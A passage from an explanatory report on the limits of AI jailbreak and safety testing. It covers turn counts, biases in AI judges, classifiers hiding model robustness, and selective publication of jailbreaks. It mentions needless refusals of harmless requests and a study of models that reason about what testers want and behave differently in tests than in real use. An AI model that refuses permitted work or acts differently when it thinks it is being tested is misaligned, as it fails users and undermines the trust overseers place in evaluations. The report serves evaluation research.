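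Under that rule, longer conversations are more likely to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, 10% of ten-reply conversations would fail, and 39% of fifty-reply ones. A failure rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of turns, just as an attack success rate means little without the number of tries.

Anthropic also warns that AI judges can favour longer replies, or call a reply safe because it contains a warning, and recommends checking the judges against human experts. The paper offers only advice and doesn't measure how much these faults have distorted earlier results. It also recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusals together, which was already standard in research and is done in some public tests. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Artificial Analysis'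 *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals.

### Why these results say little about the training examples

Suppose one company's model resists 80% of attacks and its classifier stops 90% of the rest. Another company's model resists 98% without a classifier. Both systems have an ASR of 2%, and a tester who sees only the final replies can't tell them apart. Fable 5's result of zero universal jailbreaks could likewise come from its safety examples, its classifiers or both. The training data is also secret, so nobody outside the company can connect the result to a particular balance or diversity of examples.

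Comparisons between open and commercial models have the same problem. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it doesn't compare training methods. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, they relaxed some external filters to study the models themselves, so the results applied less well to the products people use. Testers need to run tests both with and without these safeguards, but outsiders can seldom switch off a company's classifiers.

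The published record is also selective, which can make systems look more or less vulnerable than they are. Security companies have a reason to publish jailbreaks that work, but little reason to publish days of failed attempts. The New York Times article notes that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so that developers won't fix them. Developers decide which internal results to release. MLCommons published the results of its industry benchmark, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, without naming the systems. Gleave's article says that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for fixes, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak.

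Testers differ in how independent they are from AI companies. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for these companies but funds its public tests itself and controls their findings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators said that they have much less power than the companies they assess and that test results often fail to predict real-world behaviour.

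OpenAI, which can observe its models in use, has some evidence on that last point. In a recent study, models that often reasoned about what the testers wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in use, so the scores could still be used to rank the models even though they did not accurately predict how often the models would misbehave.
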